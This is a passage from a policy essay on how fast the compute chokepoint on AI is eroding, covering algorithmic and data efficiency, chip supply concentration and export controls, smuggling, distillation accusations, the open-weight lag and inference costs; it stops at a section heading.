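GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the gain between them would be about a millionfold, but Ho notes that their designs are too similar for that to be plausible. Millidge attributes most of the progress to better training data. AI companies now spend billions of dollars heavily filtering web text, generating artificial examples and paying experts to write new ones.

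The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author tested part of this explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At the largest size, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better recipes. Changing both together reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

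Their result fits the nanochat example, but it may not apply to frontier models. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they can't absorb much, while large models may learn more from a bigger collection of mixed quality. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, expert-written data and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which they say produced much of the progress of the past two years.

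The source of an improvement affects who can use it. Anyone can download a well-filtered public text collection, so better public data quickly reduces the compute a small developer needs. A company that pays experts for training examples can keep those examples to itself. Two improvements that save the same amount of compute can therefore affect the chokepoint score quite differently.

### Gains that grow with scale

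The usual estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared the Transformer, which was invented in 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design it replaced.

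If an old algorithm with compute *C* performs as well as a new one with *C*/*f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the gain from the new algorithm at that size. When *f* is constant, runs of every size save the same proportion of compute, but when *f* rises with *C*, the gain is scale-dependent and larger runs save a larger proportion.

The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Most other innovations had small gains that did not grow with scale. When the researchers reversed four later improvements to the Transformer at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, although separate tests had suggested a 3.4-fold loss. The other large gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Developers had followed a 2020 formula that gave too little compute to data,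 which reduced efficiency only slightly in small runs but nearly tenfold in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, where the total gain over the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold. The switch to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 846, the corrected formula for nearly 10, and everything else they counted for only about 2.5. On this account, much of what looked like steady progress from many discoveries came from the Transformer, whose advantage grew with the size of training runs.

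The experiments ran from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10<sup>17</sup>, so the estimate for 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP extends at least a millionfold beyond the largest LSTM run. The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the growth rate holding over that range. The two measured gains imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would reach about 14,000-fold at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the exponent behind that growth were a quarter lower at larger sizes, the advantage would be about 2,900-fold. The largest known training runs used more than 1,000 times as much compute as 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The experiments measured how well the models predict text and did not test better data or post-training.

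The paper may understate scale-dependence by treating the gain from "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies, one of which puts the gain at 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute, which would make large runs benefit more.

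Scale-dependence also means that the measured rate depends on the starting point. If developers trained ever larger Transformers without changing the algorithm, their efficiency would seem to improve every year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. It would not improve relative to last year's Transformer, so reproducing a capability that a Transformer had already reached would take as much compute as before.

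### What small developers gain

Using the paper's results, Forethought calculates that a developer who stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per run would have gained 155-fold in efficiency between 2017 and 2025, or about 1.9-fold a year. A developer whose runs grew with the general trend would have gained 21,400-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. Nearly all of the small developer's gain came from the switch to Transformers, so a small developer already using them would have gained much less.

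The same effect can slow the fall in the compute a capability needs. Suppose a capability takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the first year's improvements cut this tenfold. Suppose also that similar improvements arrive each year, but the factor by which they cut compute shrinks by about a fifth for every tenfold reduction in the size of the run. After four years, the capability takes 3.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP instead of the 10<sup>21</sup> that a tenfold cut every year would give. An actor limited to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would have to wait about ten months longer. If the factor instead shrank as sharply as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does, the requirement would never fall below about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without a different kind of improvement.

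These cases are invented, but they show how a chokepoint could erode more slowly than a headline rate suggests. That possibility also affects the choice of policy. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and restrict research into better algorithms, because its drafters expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. If past gains mostly depended on larger runs, a cap would stay effective longer by itself, and there would be less reason to restrict research.

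Scale-dependence weakens MIRI's estimate much less. Scher measured directly how much less compute later models needed to reach the same score. His sample starts in 2023, when language models already used Transformers, so a growing advantage over the LSTM can't explain the fall. Some models in his sample may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so his rates describe developers who can get such outputs. For someone training a small model without them, the rate may be closer to Patel and Han's 1.57-fold a year, at which the compute needed takes about ten years to fall a hundredfold.

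The second premise therefore holds for algorithms and data, since even the low estimates show a fall in the compute needed. But how quickly the chokepoint weakens depends on who is trying to catch up, and using a single rate for all actors probably overstates what the smallest ones can do.

### What could slow or speed up the trend

Finding better algorithms takes compute too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the original papers' experiments. Nine needed almost none because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Among the rest, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. If that continues, the median innovation will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2028.

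Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with only eight H100 chips. The Transformer took only about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, on one machine with eight much older chips. A cap on research compute would therefore probably not have prevented the Transformer, which was the most valuable invention in Gundlach and colleagues' account.

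The study counts innovations but doesn't measure how much each one helped. It also leaves out failed experiments, unpublished work at closed laboratories and later tests on larger models. Those tests matter because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, according to an OpenAI researcher whom Ho cites. A group with few chips might invent a useful method but be unable to confirm that it works in large models.

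AI systems could speed up this research by finding better algorithms, which would in turn produce better AI systems. Researchers describe the strength of this feedback loop with a number *r*. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>, then progress accelerates without more compute when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho reports that existing estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Many of them are based on efficiency improving threefold a year, and using his own figure of tenfold would make them several times higher.

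Scale-dependence has the opposite effect. If larger training runs produced much of the past gain, earlier studies credited researchers with progress that came from compute, and their values for *r* are too high. After considering both corrections, Ho concludes that a runaway loop is less likely than he used to think, though still possible. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at about 15 percent. Forethought is less sure which way the evidence points, because larger runs may reveal kinds of algorithms that no one could notice at today's scale.

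Data could be easier to automate. Patel and Han relay an argument by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could improve training data by trial and error, training models on different collections and keeping what works. But the gains from filtering a fixed supply of web text are limited, and how far artificial text can extend that supply is uncertain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether data shortages could stop such a loop and concludes that they would slow it but not prevent it from accelerating.

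Even a moderate speed-up would matter for the chokepoint. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed would become a hundredfold one, and a hundredfold margin would last one year instead of two. The leading laboratories would probably benefit first because they have the most chips for experiments, and smaller developers would gain as the new methods spread.

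## Cheaper chips and a concentrated chip supply

Cheaper chips add to the savings from better algorithms. A lower price lets more people afford compute but doesn't increase the number of companies that can supply it. The chokepoint score depends on both. A government can keep chips from a particular buyer, such as a Chinese AI company, only if there are few suppliers and they obey. Price is the main obstacle for buyers that no government has blocked.

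### How fast compute gets cheaper

The earlier dollar example assumed that a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown slightly faster since 2023, at 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. At that rate, the cost of the $100 million capability in the example falls to $1 million after 3.1 years instead of 3.2, so uncertainty about chips matters much less than uncertainty about algorithms.

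Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the growth in chip performance to denser transistors, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. More transistors let a chip do more operations at once. Specialised designs devote much of the chip to multiplying grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Lower-precision arithmetic also helps, because a chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, though each is less exact. Epoch AI's 49 percent figure excludes most of this gain because its measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so developers who switch to lower precision gain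 more than the trend suggests.

Individual chips have become more expensive. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it performs about 200 times as well.

Blocked buyers have not always shared in these gains. Nvidia made the H20 weak enough to sell in China under US export limits, and it offered only about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar. That ratio barely changed between early 2024 and mid-2025. By then, the GB300 offered about seven times the H20's peak performance per dollar. Peak performance leaves out memory speed, which matters for running models, so the practical gap may have been smaller.

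### Few suppliers at each step

To make the processor for an AI chip, a fabrication plant uses lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Other companies supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and sells the finished product.

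| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Fabrication of leading-edge processors | TSMC | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between them |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 66%, 22%, 5%, 5%, 3% |

The lithography and fabrication shares are 2025 estimates from *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In 2026, *The Closing Window* still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated. The design shares cover the last quarter of 2025 and come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which counts chips in H100-equivalents, a measure of peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. IAPS gives Nvidia a higher share, 80 to 95 percent, probably because Google kept its chips for itself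 and its cloud customers instead of selling them.

Google has since begun selling its chips to outside customers, which gives permitted buyers more choice. But TSMC makes the chips for both Nvidia and Google, so a government that can influence TSMC can restrict both.

Cheaper compute has not brought in new suppliers at the hardest steps of chip production. *The Closing Window* notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Cheaper compute has not ended scarcity either. IAPS points out that a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much in 2025 as five years earlier, after adjusting for inflation, because demand far exceeded supply.

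John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution has argued that export controls could backfire by pushing Chinese companies to develop efficient training methods. In his view, China will have both those methods and ample compute once it makes its own leading chips. IAPS accepts that controls have encouraged efficiency but denies that having less compute is an advantage overall. If it were, IAPS argues, countries would tax chip imports and companies would sell off their chips.

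### Chinese production and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI, and their share had been falling. These figures exclude smuggled chips.

Chinese production is growing from a low base. Epoch AI found that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally. A later Epoch AI dataset suggests that Huawei shipped about 300,000 in the first nine months of 2024, so the totals are uncertain. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, 22 times as many.

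Chinese factories also lack extreme ultraviolet machines and must print fine patterns with older equipment, which takes more steps. High-bandwidth memory is probably a tighter limit than processors at present. If Chinese memory makers expand in 2027 and 2028, Huawei could assemble many more chips without a breakthrough in lithography.

Smuggling may have supplied more. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Mismatched customs records are also a sign of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

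These volumes are large enough for frontier training. At 30 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier GPT-4 example, 660,000 H100s in one cluster could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about a month. In practice, the chips are spread across many buyers, and a company with a twentieth of them would need more than a year and a half.

### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use.

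Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported negligible deliveries in July. China let in the first H200s in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each buyer was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending October 25, then announced on November 17, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

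By then, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 others were in Hong Kong, and China's government was keeping them out of the mainland to encourage companies to use domestic processors. Their combined peak performance roughly equals Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. This complicates IAPS's argument, since a country short of compute did restrict imports. But it did so to build up its own suppliers, which is consistent with compute being valuable.

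### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two separate estimates of the country's compute, about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The first includes rented Western cloud capacity, and the second is an estimate of how much compute China's AI work requires. Chinese companies owned far less at the end of 2025, about one million H100-equivalents if we apply the 5 percent share to the 20 million sold worldwide.

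A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide it must obtain a licence within 90 days. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, are exempt.

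Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across linked ones. A chip's total is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, this is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit allows roughly 750 H100s. At 30 percent of peak speed, they could perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, a third of the estimated training compute of GPT-4. But if the compute needed for GPT-4's abilities has fallen threefold a year since 2023, the same chips could now reproduce those abilities in less than six weeks.

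The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporters file reports. Chip factories face stricter checks on orders from designers in restricted countries. The rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

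Before November, many companies thought that renting chips to Chinese customers abroad was legal. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau now says its rules have prohibited exports for this purpose since 2023. The new rule is interim and open to public comment until January 2027, so its details could change.

### Chips already sold

Export rules work best before chips are sold. *The Closing Window* argues that governments can track new production much more easily than chips already in use, and that once hardware has spread widely, they may be unable to reverse it.

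According to Epoch AI, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of them were running. Epoch AI also found that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If the 71 percent share also holds for chips sold, everyone else owned about 5.8 million H100-equivalents.

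Old chips soon become a small share of the total because sales grow so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, chips sold by the end of 2025 will make up only about 9 percent of the stock two years later, even if none wear out. A government that controls new production can therefore decide who keeps up with the frontier. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI chips generally last for several years. In 2027, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will still be able to do all the training they can do today. The existing stock therefore remains a problem for controlling any fixed level of capability, however fast new sales grow.

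### What keeps supply tight

Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At these rates, the share of new chips needed for a frontier run doubles each year, unless developers let it run for longer. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

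Power is another constraint. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A cluster of 660,000 H100s would therefore need more than 900 megawatts, enough for nearly a million US homes. Smugglers may deliver that many chips, but powering them all in one place without attracting attention would be far harder. A gigawatt-scale site also takes about two years to build.

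Scarcity makes it easier for suppliers to refuse customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not reduce total revenue because other customers were waiting for the company's newest chips. If supply caught up with demand, refusing Chinese customers would cost Nvidia more, giving it a stronger reason to lobby against the controls.

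### The part that falls with price

The cost barrier for permitted buyers falls as chips improve. A company with $1 million could buy 38 H100s at the 2025 price of $26,000 each, not counting servers and electricity. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, the chips would take a little over three months to perform 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the 2023 US order's reporting threshold for biological models. Spending the same amount on GB300s would cut the time to about six weeks. Concentration at ASML and TSMC does little to stop such a purchase, because the order is too small to stand out and the buyer is not on any list.

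The power to refuse a named buyer depends on how many companies can make the chips, whether governments agree on whom to refuse, and how many chips reach refused buyers through smuggling and rental, so it doesn't fall with price. US policy on the H200 changed within months, while the number of companies able to make leading chips stayed almost the same. For China, the chokepoint is therefore likely to weaken through political decisions, smuggling or domestic production before cheaper chips alone remove it. For a small company in a permitted country, the chokepoint weakens with each new generation of chips.

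## Distillation, released weights and the cost of running models

Export controls limit how many chips a company can buy, but a company without enough chips can still benefit from someone else's training run. It can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or download a model whose developer has published the weights. Either way, obtaining a capability can take far less compute than creating it did.

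### How distillation works

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) produces training material for a cheaper one (the student). A developer collects thousands of questions in a field such as programming, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning. The developer then removes wrong or badly written answers, which is easiest in mathematics and programming because software can check the results. Finally, the developer trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, much as it would train a model on ordinary text.

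Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. These probabilities contain more information than the word the teacher outputs, but customers of a commercial model usually see only the text. Most writers now also use the term for training on that text.

An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT that Hugging Face released in 2019. It had 40 percent fewer weights than BERT but kept about 97 percent of its performance on language tests. Hugging Face trained it on eight chips for about 90 hours, roughly 3 percent of the chip time that Facebook had used for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. That figure excludes the chip time Google had already used to train BERT.

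Newer student models also learn to reason. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

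| Model | Weights used per word | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. The smallest student therefore gained little of R1's skill at science, even though it solved most of the MATH problems.

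The distillation itself took little compute. The examples contain around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and training takes about six operations per weight for each token. One pass through the examples with the 32-billion-weight student therefore takes about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which eight H100s could complete in about four days at 30 percent of peak speed. Alibaba had already trained that student on roughly 18 trillion tokens. Anyone who repeats the distillation with the published models relies on large training runs by Alibaba and DeepSeek but doesn't have to repeat them.

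Researchers have done the same with closed American models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. A February 2026 paper from the same university and the delivery company Meituan describes training a smaller model on plans that GPT-4o wrote for teams of AI agents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team pays for an expensive query once and can reuse the answer.

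### How far a student can catch up

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho considers whether distillation could make up for a gap of that size. Distilled Qwen models reached GPQA scores that would otherwise have required several times as much pretraining compute, and MATH scores that would have required at least a hundred times as much. Ho suspects that the savings depend heavily on the choice of test.

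Broader evidence suggests a smaller saving. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than their teachers, yet people who compared answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

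By the earlier estimates, a fivefold saving equals about 18 months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, or about eight months at tenfold. But the saving doesn't compound, because a developer that already learns from the best available teacher can't gain the same factor again the following year. Some of the measured rates of catch-up progress probably include this saving already.

Distillation also requires someone to train a frontier model first to serve as the teacher, and that model's owner can keep it private or sell it only to selected customers. In many settings, distillation alone is unlikely to produce strong reasoning, because models usually learn that through large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes the developer's own compute. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

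Small students lose more, as the table shows, and Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Training for the tests can hide the loss, so a government that judges a student's danger by its test scores may overestimate that danger, unless the dangerous skill is one that the developer chose to copy.

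### The accusations against Chinese developers

When DeepSeek released its chatbot in early 2025, many experts said that the company had used distillation, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models and had used third-party routing services to hide where their requests came from. The News reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions.

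In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that month, Anthropic accused three companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

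Ho estimates about 10,000 tokens per exchange, so MiniMax would have obtained at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the R1 examples, and DeepSeek only 1.5 billion. But the number of tokens is a poor measure of the data's value, because some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning or write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

The US government took up the issue in April. In a memo that named no companies, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, Defense One (2026) reported. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department also sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the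 matter with foreign governments, TechRadar reported.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said six companies had extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked the core group to Moonshot.

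China's Commerce Ministry called the September allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that companies routinely distil their own models, but it objects to competitors distilling its models through false accounts and against its terms. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

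Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic published its counts, an approximate prompt and its grounds for blaming each company, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but not the account records themselves. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a newer claim from October that both companies had trained their latest models largely on answers from OpenAI's flagship. That claim relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical records to support it. The American companies also have a commercial interest in accusing their competitors. The papers that Reuters reviewed are better evidence that Chinese researchers train on American models' answers, because the researchers describe doing it themselves. However, the papers don't show how much the leading Chinese models gained.

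A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Ho's estimate is consistent with both views. If distillation cuts the compute a company needs fivefold and the company has a tenth of its rival's compute, distillation could be the largest single factor and still leave a twofold compute gap for other factors to explain.

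ByteDance may offer a rough comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that this would slow its progress. Ho guesses that its Doubao Pro model performs poorly for the compute it took, which would be consistent with distillation having a real benefit. But this is a guess about one company, and the inefficiency could have many other causes.

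Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because companies need advanced chips to do it at scale. But the final training step doesn't need many. Training a 32-billion-weight student on one pass through 100 billion tokens would take about 12 days on 64 H100s. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, because a developer uses the teacher to write or grade tasks but runs its own model through them many times.

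### The open-weight lag

Publishing weights spreads a capability more completely than distillation does, because users get the whole model and no one can recall the copies. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

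For each day, the researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. When they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap could be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for public ones, and companies that build closed models don't always release their best ones.

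Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and roughly an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. If Moonshot used other companies' models to make its training data, the Kimi K2.5 figure leaves out the compute that went into those models.

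In July, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, a smaller gap than a year earlier. But Epoch AI's general measure of the lag had widened slightly from three months, so there is no clear trend across fields. AISI warns that its results can't support conclusions about other capabilities. The results also don't predict whether open models will match the sudden jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

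Later results support that caution. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyberattack tasks. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A model can be only a few months behind and still trail by a wide margin if the leaders improved sharply during those months.

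The lag also depends on a few companies' decisions. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Baidu, previously committed to closed models, published ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Meta's chief executive called open models "the path forward" in 2024, but the company later moved away from that strategy. If the few developers able to train near-frontier models stopped publishing them, the lag would lengthen even if training kept getting cheaper.

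### Running one copy and running many

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the memory of a chip or group of chips. R1 has 671 billion weights, though it uses only 37 billion for each word. At one byte each, all the weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. The 32-billion-weight student needs only 16 gigabytes if the user rounds each weight to half a byte, so it fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes. In this case, distillation barely reduced the work per word but greatly reduced the memory needed, which matters most to someone who owns a single card.

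Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. Small models may do worse in practice than their scores suggest, for the reasons given above. Even so, a capability that required a large data centre to create may run on a home computer about a year later.

AISI tested models in a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It estimated the cost of one 100-million-token run at the developers' advertised prices. Multiplying that estimate by the number of runs gives the total cost.

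| Model | One run | 10,000 runs | 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $850,000 | $85 million |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $460,000 | $46 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $11,900 | $1.2 million |

The cheapest model was the weakest of these on the simulated network, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11. Price mattered more on easier tasks. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 across tasks that both solved every time. Actual costs may differ because AISI ran the open models through other providers.

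*The Price of Progress* found that reaching a fixed score on standard tests gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. If that rate applied to GLM-5.2's million runs, their cost would fall from $46 million to between $460,000 and $1.8 million in two years. But running the best systems on the hardest tests has become more expensive, partly because they reason for longer. Someone with a good open model and one graphics card may therefore be unable to afford the long reasoning that produced the model's published scores.

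### Where the chokepoint moves

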